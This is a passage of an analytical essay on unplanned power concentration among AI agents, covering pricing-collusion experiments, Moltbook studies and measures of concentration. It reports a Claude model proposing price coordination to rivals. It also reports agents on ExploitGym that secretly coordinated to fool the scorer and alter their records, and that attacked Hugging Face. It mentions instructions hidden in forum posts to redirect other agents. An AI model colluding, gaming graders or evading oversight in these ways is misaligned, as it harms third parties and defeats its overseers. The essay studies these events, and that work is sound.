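4. They count this as punishment if the response is larger than a firm interested only in today's profit would make, and if the forced cut doesn't pay.

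Q-learning programs clearly pass this test. When one agent cut its price, they responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first lost money. Researchers still argue about how much of Q-learners' high pricing comes from strategy and how much from the way they learn.

Language models did much worse. Tran and Yu asked nine of them to set prices, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a firm that cared only about today's profit would have matched only 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

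Fish and colleagues report that their own results still hold with GPT-5.2. The two findings may not conflict, because Tran and Yu's sessions were a third as long and used only one of the two sets of instructions.

The other models mostly set prices out of habit rather than strategy. Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, which shouldn't affect a real strategy, and six of seven results changed. They also told one model to consider only the current round, so the prospect of retaliation should not have affected its prices. Its prices still followed its rival's in the way Fish and colleagues had taken as a sign of punishment. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

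Tran and Yu trained small models to set prices against different rivals. Some faced a rival that always copied their last price, and these learned to keep prices high. Others faced a rival that kept undercutting them, and these learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then set copies of each model against each other. Both kinds of pair could end up charging about twice their costs and earning about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

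A customer who saw only the prices could not have told the two kinds of pair apart, but forcing one copy to cut its price revealed the difference. In the first kind, the other copy didn't react, so cutting the price would have been profitable. Each copy was acting on what it had learned in training, so their pricing had a common cause. In the second kind, the other copy matched the cut, and the cut lost money. This is tacit coordination if a rule of copying the rival's last price counts as expressing an expectation.

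The second kind of pair was also fragile. Only four of nine training runs produced copies that punished a 10% cut enough to make it unprofitable, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other copy matched them.

### What keeps prices high

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers to see which differences would lower prices. The sellers were agents running on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers ran each version ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. They told "patient" agents to value future profits.

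| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents told to care only about the current round | about 0% |
| One of each | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a larger model | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
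| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first two rows are good evidence that these high prices depend on the agents thinking about the future, as in the petrol station example. They don't prove that agents punish price cuts, because Keppo and colleagues measured prices but didn't test how agents respond when one of them is forced to cut its price.

Differences in the agents' aims or information lowered prices, but a difference in ability hardly did. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. So a market in which every firm buys roughly the same agent and gives it roughly the same instructions seems more at risk of high prices than one with varied software, even if some firms can afford a better model than others.

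How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market with identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. When agents saw a full record of both firms' prices and set a new price every round, prices stayed high and consumers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Prices fell close to the competitive level, and consumers received 95% of the gains, when agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds.

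In a separate test with goods that were not identical, hiding the rival's prices roughly halved how far prices rose towards the monopoly level, and replacing the full record with a summary had a similar effect. Bichler and colleagues ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely.

In one run between two differently configured agents, each could see the other's prices. Over the last 100 rounds, the first agent always charged the maximum. The second charged the same in two-thirds of the rounds and slightly less in the rest, winning every customer when it charged less. The second agent earned 66% of the profit, and the first never retaliated. Their joint profit was 98% of what a monopolist would have made, so prices stayed near the monopoly level without punishment. This run may not be typical.

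Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues cite one study of real markets, by Assad and others, which found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose only when all the local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. This fits the idea that the algorithms adjust to one another, but it doesn't show whether they punish price cuts. Higher prices also take money from drivers without necessarily giving the stations lasting power over them, so even clear tacit coordination need not concentrate power.

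### When agents can talk

In most of the pricing experiments, agents cannot send each other messages. When they can, they may coordinate explicitly. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in a business simulation and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked."

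A much larger case followed in July 2026, and this time the developers had tried to keep the agents apart. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face's systems. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. One of the three investigators was from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

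Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. Many of the agents given these began looking for other ways to pass. One set up the main message board and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. They shared ideas for cheating and then organised larger projects to fool the automated scorer. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

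The agents coordinated explicitly. One became a leading organiser, and METR estimates it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work so the scorer wouldn't notice the cheating. This was close to a conspiracy, although no human planned it.

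The agents had the same aim largely because they faced the same scorer, many had impossible tasks, and many ran on the same models. The message board let them pursue that aim together.

About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, and most of the agents that OpenAI launched do not appear on the board. We can't count all of these agents as refusing, because many may never have found the board, and some that did may have stopped running before the attack began. On the afternoon of 11 July, with the attack under way, the vast majority of the agents active on the board were taking part. At least one agent did refuse, on the grounds that what it saw was malicious.

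METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Some communication was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any important removals there. The account of why the agents in the transcripts acted as they did relies heavily on their written reasoning, and Tran and Yu's experiments show that what a model writes can be a poor guide to what it does.

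### How behaviour spreads between agents

If agents can read one another's messages, a behaviour may spread among them much like an infection and become common, even though few of them would have started it. If each agent that takes up a practice passes it on to 0.8 others on average, a single agent will lead to about five adopters, including itself. If each passes it on to 1.5 others, the tenth round of copying alone adds about 58. A message board makes spreading easier because messages remain after the agent that wrote them has stopped running.

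According to METR, the agents developed shared terms in this way for managing the work, such as HOLD and VETO. Many also shared the belief that the scorer would read their records to check how they had found an answer, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. The agent that founded the board passed this belief on to a newcomer, which then organised hundreds of agents to get around the supposed check.

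It is hard to tell how much of this spread from one agent to another. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so the board would have grown even if agents hadn't recruited one another. Agents with the same model and the same impossible task might also have had the same idea separately. The false belief originally came from a published paper about ExploitGym that any of them could have read. Distinguishing spread from common cause would require comparing agents that found the board with otherwise identical agents that didn't, but METR's analysis includes only agents that took part.

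A single line of text can change an agent's behaviour. Tran and Yu added a line with a suggested price to the instructions of 19 models they had trained, and 12 of them abandoned the price they had learned and kept to the suggested one. The researchers wrote that line, but if agents can write text that other agents read, one agent could change the behaviour of many others in the same way.

This kind of spread is much faster than the one Kulveit and colleagues described, in which Sydney's behaviour reached later models through their training data. It may also be easier to stop, since cutting off communication would prevent agents from passing on new habits. They would still share the habits that came from having the same training.

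### Has anyone found chance alignment?

Researchers have documented three of the ladder's four rungs among AI systems. The July incident is a clear case of explicit coordination, and it harmed a real company. The evidence for common cause covers hundreds of models. The evidence for tacit coordination is good for Q-learning programs in simulated markets but weaker for language models, which often keep prices high for other reasons.

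None of these studies shows chance alignment. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but on Helm both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of these. Agreement this close can't plausibly be luck, so the models probably share something that neither company has disclosed.

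AI developers train on overlapping data, copy one another's methods and sell to customers who want similar things, so other apparent cases of chance alignment will probably turn out to have a common cause too. A convincing example would probably involve systems that do different jobs, such as a tax office's audit model, a newspaper's summarising program and a charity's chatbot. Researchers rarely study such systems together, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that chance alignment is rare.

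## Does influence become unequal in populations of AI agents?

AI agents can act alike without influencing one another. Influence becomes unequal only if some agents shape what the rest do. Researchers have looked for such unequal influence in games, in simulated societies and, since early 2026, on a real website for agents. Results from the games are easiest to interpret because the researchers control everything the agents know.

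### How 24 agents agree on a letter

People follow many conventions that nobody chose for them, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models develop conventions too. They used the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people. In the main version, 24 copies of one model play like this:

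1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees the same ten letters in a random order and picks one, without knowing what the other will pick.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five games, including both players' choices and the points. Then the program picks another pair.

The instructions describe a game with a single partner. They don't mention a group, and no agent earns anything if the whole group agrees.

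At first most pairs fail to match. Then one letter becomes a little more common, agents that encounter it switch to it, and soon all 24 use it. With three of the four models Ashery and colleagues tested, the agents agreed on a letter within about fifteen rounds. Groups of 200 agents also agreed on one. This is tacit coordination, because each agent adjusts to what it expects its next partner to choose.

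Some letters won far more often than others, even though no letter is better than another. The clearest case is a version with only two letters, Q and M. All 40 groups of agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 settled on M, although the agents chose M only 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin.

To see why, Ashery and colleagues followed the agents' first three games. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to its partner's. In the second game agents still chose M about half the time, but in the third they began to favor it. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56% of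 the time in the third game. The more agents play M, the more often others meet it and switch, so a small preference for M can grow until every agent plays it.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can be biased even when its members are not, which is true if the members are tested before they have any memories. But each copy leaned towards M when responding to certain histories, and a researcher could have found this by giving a single agent an invented history. The copies' shared training therefore helped determine which letter won, while tacit coordination led the whole group to use it. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups split 26 to 14. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

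### Agents that never give way

Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues made some of its agents play the other letter whatever their partners did. They then looked for the smallest number of these committed agents that could make the whole group switch.

| Model | Agents in the group | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
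| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Claude's threshold was close to that, but those of the Llama models ranged from far below to far above it. The models' numbers are rough, since each comes from ten runs, or three for Llama 3. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three games.

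One stubborn Llama 3 agent was enough to make 47 others change their letter, but only in the direction the group already leaned. A change in the other direction, away from M, took six stubborn agents, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any. The lone agent could set off only a change that the model's training had made likely.

The committed agents win because the others adapt to them, whereas the eleven shareholders win because the other votes mostly cancel out. Agents give up little by adapting in this game, because every letter earns the same reward. Agents that earned more from one letter would presumably be harder to persuade to switch.

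Nobody gains money or authority when a group settles on M, but a similar process could matter more if the convention were about which payment service to use or whose instructions to trust. Ashery and colleagues also warn that an attacker could plant instructions in a few agents to steer the norms of a whole group.

### Five hundred simulated users

Although conventions make agents alike, agents on a social network can become unequal because some gain far more followers than others. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 users, each played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. They based the users' ages, incomes, political views and interests on a survey of American voters.

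The simulation runs for 10,000 steps. At each step, a random user can write a post about a news story, repost another user's post or follow another user. The user sees ten posts, five from users they follow and five from users they don't.

Larooij and Törnberg measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. It averaged 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts.

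Larooij and Törnberg conclude that this inequality can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their program used a simple one. It favoured posts that already had many reposts when it chose the five posts from strangers. When they showed the newest posts instead, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203. The success of MusicLab's songs also became more unequal when the site sorted them by popularity.

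Some inequality remained, but part of it would arise by chance. If users picked whom to follow at random, with an average of seven followers each, the coefficient would be about 0.21. If reposts were distributed at random, it would be about 0.50, because there was only about one repost per post and many posts would get none. The simulated users themselves therefore do seem to concentrate attention, though much less than the headline figures suggest.

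The newest-first feed was one of six remedies that Larooij and Törnberg tried, and it had a drawback. It strengthened the link between how partisan users were and how much attention they got. The other five did less to reduce inequality:

- Favouring posts with few reposts helped somewhat. The most popular user still had 132 followers.
- Showing more posts from the other political side changed little, since users kept engaging with people they agreed with.
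- Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened the advantage of partisan users, but it slightly increased inequality, because a few high-scoring posts got most of the attention.
- Hiding the numbers of followers and reposts had little effect on inequality.
- Hiding users' biographies also had little effect.

Users often gave follower counts as a reason for following someone, but the most popular user still had about 190 followers when nobody could see the counts.

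Larooij and Törnberg did not try to match the figures of any real platform, so their results are better evidence for a mechanism than for the size of its effect. Having followers is also very different from having control. A user with 203 followers reaches more people than one with seven, but can't take anything from those people or make them do anything.

### Nine agents and a ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an older simulation, measured obedience directly. It tested whether agents would follow the path Thomas Hobbes described, from a war of all against all to submission to a single sovereign. It used GPT-3.5, an early model by today's standards, to play nine agents with some land and food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. An agent facing a robber could fight back or concede, and conceding made the robber its superior.

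In all four of Dai and colleagues' baseline runs, every agent ended up under one ruler, and in one run this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs with varied settings, robberies fell from 39% of all actions before there was a ruler to 4% afterwards. Dai and colleagues compare this structure to the one in Hobbes's theory, and say that their results aren't direct evidence about human societies.

Much of this outcome followed from the rules. A concession was permanent, and an agent that conceded brought all its subordinates with it. The number of independent agents could only fall, so eight concessions were enough to leave one ruler. Elias's lordships end up under one crown for the same reason, if defeated lords can never come back. The rules also partly account for the fall in violence, because they did not let subordinates resist their superior.

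The instructions account for most of the rest of the outcome. An agent with ten units of land harvested five units of food on an average day and ate one, so the agents could have lived by farming, although Dai and colleagues call the starting conditions scarce. But the researchers told them in the prompt that they were self-centred, that glory mattered more than survival and that farming would not improve their social position. They also told the agents that after many defeats by the same robber, resisting would no longer be "the correct option".

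It is harder to tell how much came from the model's training text. GPT-3.5 had very probably learned from many summaries of Hobbes, and the prompts used his words "glory" and "commonwealth". Researchers could test this by describing the same scenario in neutral language, and by giving subordinates the option to leave and seeing whether they stay.

The rules made a single ruler the only stable outcome, but the agents' own decisions still affected how soon it came. When Dai and colleagues cut the agents' memory to a single day, the group took more than 90 days on average to submit to one ruler, probably because agents forgot how often they had lost. When they made the model's answers more predictable, agents did nothing but rob and fight back, and sometimes no ruler emerged.

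The ruler could take any subordinate's land or food, which is closer to real control than a high follower count. But the program enforced that right, so no agent had to work out how to keep eight others obedient, which real rulers must do.

### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied its first twelve days and found 15,083 accounts that posted or commented. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped who replied to whom. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared discussions of five topics on Moltbook with discussions on Reddit.

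| What the researchers counted | On Moltbook | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes received (Price and colleagues) | Gini 0.992; top 1% of accounts received 97% | None |
| Posts written (Price and colleagues) | Gini 0.601 | None |
| Posts and comments written (*Social Simulacra in the Wild*) | Gini 0.84 | Gini 0.47 on Reddit |
| Comments and replies received (Hou and Ji) | Top 10% of agents received nearly half | None for this share |

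The figure for writing is the only one in the table with a human counterpart, and other studies of Moltbook report similar values. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds 0.839, and Price and colleagues find 0.861 for posts and comments together. But the figure measures how much agents write, not whether anyone pays attention. An agent can also write far more than a person. According to *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes.

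Posting often does not seem to be enough to attract followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.25 between how often agents post and how many followers they have. The correlation between followers and karma, the site's reputation score, is 0.43. The study treats karma as a sign of trust, but karma and followers both measure popularity, so we would expect them to correlate anyway.

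The figure for upvotes is the most striking but also the least reliable. One post had 886,840 upvotes, nearly 60 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw post or comment. Perhaps a huge number of accounts voted without posting or commenting, or somebody automated the votes. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, gives a highest score of only 8,014. It is hard to reconcile the two numbers, though the site may have removed inflated votes, for instance, or the archive may have missed some posts. Even when Price and colleagues leave out the top 1% of accounts, upvotes remain very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.786.

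Accounts that posted early received far more upvotes. The first quarter to post averaged 1,692 and the last quarter averaged 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. Early accounts had more time to collect votes, but having twelve days instead of two would explain only a sixfold difference if votes came in steadily. The pattern fits preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues point out that it would also fit other explanations. The first accounts may have had more skilled operators, help from the site or less competition.

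Attention on Moltbook also went mostly one way. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first only about 1% of the time. That figure excludes replies to comments, so it misses authors who answered commenters under their own posts. Hou and Ji included such replies and still found less reciprocity than in human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching Moltbook and Reddit by age. It compares Moltbook's first six months with the six months after Reddit let users create their own communities in January 2008, and reports weaker coherence and reciprocity on Moltbook.

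Unequal influence at one moment does not show that the same agents remain influential. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that a few agents wrote a large share of the comments, but even the agents who received the most comments got a small share of the total. It concludes that "durable structural authority does not emerge." This need not contradict Price and colleagues, who counted upvotes over twelve days, because an agent could collect thousands of upvotes for one post and never attract much discussion again.

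### Who was behind the accounts?

The Moltbook studies describe accounts, and nobody knows how many of those accounts were independent agents. The security company Wiz got into the site's database soon after the site opened. Wiz's Gal Nagli found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and he called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, about 1.5 million agent accounts belonged to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each.

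Counting accounts can hide inequality between people. If 100 accounts each receive ten upvotes, the Gini coefficient across accounts is 0. But if one person runs 88 of them and twelve people run one each, the coefficient across the thirteen people is about 0.80. The person with 88 accounts could also make them upvote one another, and an observer would think that a large independent audience liked the posts.

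Even a genuine agent acts partly on its owner's behalf. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting, although some owners leave more to the agent than others. People also got around Moltbook's checks to send large amounts of spam and to hide instructions for other agents inside posts. If such a post redirected somebody else's agent, the person behind the post would have held the influence. Hou and Ji therefore call Moltbook a hybrid of humans and AI, not a society that agents organised for themselves.

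*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to try to separate those a person prompted from those agents made by themselves. Agents that run by themselves check the site at regular intervals, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment, so irregular posting suggests that a person is involved. This method can detect someone who keeps stepping in, but not someone who writes the agent's opinions into a file once and then leaves the agent to post on schedule.

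Price and colleagues could see how many votes each post on Moltbook received but not who cast them, so they could not tell whether influence became concentrated without a plan. A few owners may have promoted their own agents with fleets of other accounts, in which case at least part of the inequality was deliberate. Or most of the upvotes may have come from agents reading what others had already upvoted, which could have produced the inequality without anyone planning it.

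### How far is attention from control?

An upvote may show that an account liked a post, but it doesn't show that the account did anything differently afterwards. To call this kind of popularity a power relation, we would need evidence that popular agents changed what other agents did. The naming game provides such evidence because the researchers added the committed agents themselves and watched the others respond. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came closer to real-world control, since some of the agents assigned tasks to others.

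Attention can lead to control if it brings something that others need. A popular agent might recommend software that thousands of other agents install, or persuade their owners to buy a digital currency. Moltbook had many posts about creating and promoting such currencies, and Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of accounts that all promoted the same one. The Moltbook measurements described here don't include financial data, so they don't show whether popular agents or their owners profited.

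None of these studies found agents with control over real money, force or law. The company that ran Moltbook had more control than any agent on it. It could change how the site ranked posts, remove accounts or shut the site down. Meta acquired those abilities when it bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* shows no detectable change in the number of posts or comments around that date.

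## How could unplanned concentration be detected, and who would answer for it?

People who worry about concentrated power usually look for culprits. They search AI models for hidden loyalties, read company emails for signs of a deal and ask who met whom. They learn something important if they find a plot but much less if they don't, because power may be gathering without one, as it once did around the Medici. Investigators therefore also need measurements that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

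### Shares and independent decisions

The easiest thing to measure is who holds the resources that AI needs. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Nvidia's 83% share of the AI chip market alone contributes about 6,900.

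The index is less informative about the three companies that hold two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. If their shares are equal and many small firms hold the rest, the score is only about 1,500, because the index counts them as three separate decision-makers. When all three always make the same choice on a question, they act like one company with two-thirds of the market, which would score at least 4,400.

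So it also matters how independent the decisions are. Suppose 100 lenders each use a different AI system, and the decisions of any two systems have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always match. The average of n decisions with correlation r varies as much as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) unrelated ones, so the 100 lenders count as only about nine independent lenders. Adding more hardly helps, since a thousand would still count as just under ten.

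Shared mistakes are more revealing than shared decisions, as with the language models' exam answers. A regulator could send all the systems test applications to which it knows the right answer, and count the mistakes they share. A single count would be hard to interpret, but one that rose every year would be a warning.

### Can the losers still win?

Here, power counts as concentrated only if other people can no longer change the outcome. Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist at Washington University in St Louis, proposes a related test of legitimacy. She argues in *On power and responsibility* (2006) that power relations are more legitimate the more they allow the people they affect to help shape and reshape them.

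Appeal records can be misleading evidence. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 10 win. The 50% success rate looks healthy, but many of the other 980 may have decided not to appeal because they expected to lose. An auditor could pick 100 of the 1,000 at random and give each a free lawyer. If 30 win, about 300 of the original refusals could have been reversed, compared with the 10 that were.

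Courts and appeals are only one kind of check. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes between formal checks, such as law and elections, checks on hard power, such as the wide distribution of money and military force, and soft checks, such as access to information. It argues that losing one makes it much easier to lose the others. So an auditor who found that elections still worked would also need to know whether voters could find out what the people they elected were doing.

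### An index of power

Researchers proposed a broader measure at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, start from pairs of actors. They follow Robert Dahl in separating several aspects of the power that A has over B:

- A's bases are its resources, such as data, money or expertise.
- A's means are the ways it uses them, such as passing a law or funding research.
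- The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect.
- The degree is how far A changes the probability of each of those actions.
- The costs are what A pays to influence B, and what B pays to comply or refuse.

Suppose a cloud company offers a university free computing time. The company's data centres are the base of its power, the offer is the means, and the university's choice of research topics is the scope. If the offer raises the chance that a university laboratory studies the company's own models from 20% to 60%, the degree of power is 40 percentage points. If the laboratory would have to close without the offer, refusing would do it great harm.

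Kim and colleagues, who include Seth Lazar, suggest starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They have designed a framework for the index but have not yet measured anything. They recommend choosing the indicators with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for prestigious experts to dominate the group.

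The framework's definition of power is a drawback for studying unplanned concentration because it covers only influence that pushes others in a direction consistent with what the influencer wants. This condition excludes accidental effects, such as the head teacher making one tutor indispensable by posting exam marks. The researchers could drop it, since they can measure degree and scope without knowing what anyone wanted. They would also need to score technology companies separately, which they allow for, because otherwise one company could take over all its rivals without changing the sector's score.

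### What crises bring out

Measurements from ordinary times may also miss power that nobody is using. *Crises reveal centralisation* (Schubert, 2023) describes two mistakes that make power look more dispersed than it is. "Extrapolation from normalcy" means assuming that whoever seems to have power in quiet times will also have it in a crisis. "Naive behaviourism" means assuming that power always shows up in official, easily observable actions. Companies make most of their own decisions in peacetime, but in the Second World War many governments put much of the economy under central control. During the Covid pandemic, governments shut businesses and kept people at home.

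Schubert thinks governments usually hold back because of liberal ideology, not weakness. He expects the US government to step in if it comes to see a company's progress in AI as a security threat. Companies know this, so they may try to look less threatening or keep in close touch with officials, in which case the government influences them without issuing any orders.

Crises can create power as well as reveal it, as when French kings turned emergency taxes into permanent ones. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because the powers a government has on the first day of a crisis are mostly ones it already had, while those it has two years later may be new. Crises can also reveal that a government is weaker than it looked, as when Google and Apple decided how Covid contact-tracing apps would work.

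A ministry that relies on an AI system could switch it off for a week, before any emergency, to see whether its staff can still do the work. If they can't, the minister's legal right to cancel the contract is of little practical use.

### Telling the rungs apart

Once measurements suggest that power is concentrating, an investigator can ask which rung of the ladder explains it. Each of these tests changes one thing and watches what follows:

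| To distinguish | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit from tacit coordination | Cut off communication between the parties | Parties that relied on messages struggle to agree on anything new. Tacit coordination continues as long as they can see what the others do. |
| Tacit coordination from common cause | Make one party act differently where the others can see it | Parties that were adjusting to one another respond. Parties with only a common cause carry on as before. |
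| Common cause from chance alignment | Replace the suspected cause, such as a shared model, for some parties | If it was the cause, those parties drift away from the rest. If the match was chance, the replacement makes no particular difference. |

Regulators can rarely experiment on banks or ministries, but AI companies unintentionally run something like an experiment whenever they update a model. Suppose 40 banks use one model and 60 use others. If the 40 all change their lending on the day their model changes, the model is probably a common cause. If the 60 follow a few weeks later, they may be reacting to the 40. The regulator would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a change in interest rates.

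None of these tests shows whether the company that supplied the model wanted the result. To find that out, investigators still need emails, training instructions and witnesses. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* suggests asking whether imagining someone consciously trying to concentrate power is a good way to understand events, and expects most cases to fall between yes and no. Investigators could also tell the company what they found and see whether the company changes the model.

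### Nobody to shoot

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot a man who has come to knock down his house with a tractor. The driver says he would lose his job if he refused, and another driver would take his place. The farmer thinks of shooting the president of the bank, but the bank gets its orders from the East. The driver says that perhaps there is nobody to shoot. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2008) uses this scene to illustrate a disagreement about cases in which people have clearly lost some freedom but nobody seems responsible.

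Lukes thinks we look for power partly to find out whom to hold responsible. He doesn't require intention, since officials can have power over people through effects they never intended or by failing to act. But someone, alone or with others, must have been able to make a difference. He attributes an outcome to structure rather than power if nobody could have changed it.

Hayward replies that this excludes some of the constraints that matter most. In older American cities, poor and black residents struggled to find decent housing partly because employers and middle-class white families had moved away, which reduced the cities' tax revenue. Nobody coordinated these moves, and few people would blame a family for choosing a suburb. But laws and public spending encouraged the moves. Legislators could change those laws, for example by limiting suburbs' freedom to ban blocks of flats or to spend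 their taxes only on their own residents. Hayward thinks scholars of power should study such constraints as power, because people made them and can change them.

Hayward traces part of the pattern to the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages on close to a third of new US housing between the 1930s and the early 1960s. Less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. The agency backed loans to white families on condition that they bought homes in racially exclusive areas, which gave them a financial interest in keeping those areas white. She writes that no government agency discriminated in this way by 2008, but homeowners who were only protecting their investment still helped sustain the pattern. It could continue without the plan that helped create it, unlike the Florentine case, in which a plan grew out of an accidental advantage.

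Lukes worries that talk of structure allows powerful people to blame "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that under the constitution state and local officials were the first responders. But a sheriff in Michigan sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes admits that people will disagree about when structure leaves officials no choice, and he thinks the concept of power should keep that question open.

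Despite their debate, the two draw the same distinction between moral responsibility, which is about praise and blame, and political responsibility, which can oblige people to fix a problem even if they were not at fault. In *Agency and structure* (2008), Dowding argues that we can describe the same world in terms of agency or structure without contradiction, and that the choice depends on our question and on whom we want to hold responsible.

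For AI, Hayward's approach is better for finding a problem, and Lukes's is better for getting someone to fix it. Suppose twenty firms use the same model to screen job applicants, and it wrongly rejects the same woman twenty times. Hayward would count this as a constraint worth studying even though no firm meant to shut her out. Lukes would ask who could have made a difference. No single firm could have done much, but the company that trained the model or a regulator could have.

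### Sharing responsibility without sharing blame

Often thousands of people contribute to a result that none of them can change alone. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2005) considers what such people owe to those who suffer from it, using the clothing trade as an example. The US retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised many small factories, and some of the work went out to people's homes.

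A factory owner who breaks labour law is to blame for that. But he may truthfully say that he is close to bankruptcy and would lose his orders if he paid more. Young expects that if he closed, two other factories would open. She calls this *structural injustice*, in which many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and the combined result exposes large groups to domination or deprivation while benefiting others.

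The usual way to assign responsibility, which Young calls the liability model, is to find the person whose voluntary action caused a harm and blame them. She keeps this model for people like the law-breaking factory owner, but adds a "social connection model", in which everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. It differs from liability in five ways:

1. Finding one person guilty doesn't clear everyone else.
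2. It questions conditions that people normally take for granted, such as how much a retailer spends on advertising compared with wages.
3. It is mainly about preventing future harm rather than punishing past harm.
4. Each person is responsible in part, although nobody can measure their exact contribution.
5. People can meet this responsibility only by acting with others.

Even the workers share responsibility, because they have the strongest interest in change and know the most about their factories. People with more power to influence the process have more responsibility. On this view, a manager who bought the same screening model as everyone else has done nothing blameworthy, but she should still do something about the rejected applicant, perhaps by pressing her industry association to test whether its members' models make the same mistakes.

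Young admits that she has not worked out how much each person owes, and that most of us take part in more unjust processes than we could work to change. The paper *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* adds that her model plays down real guilt, such as that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Similarly, an AI company that knew its model was shutting people out could say that responsibility was widely shared. Young would presumably answer that the company's knowledge makes it liable as well.

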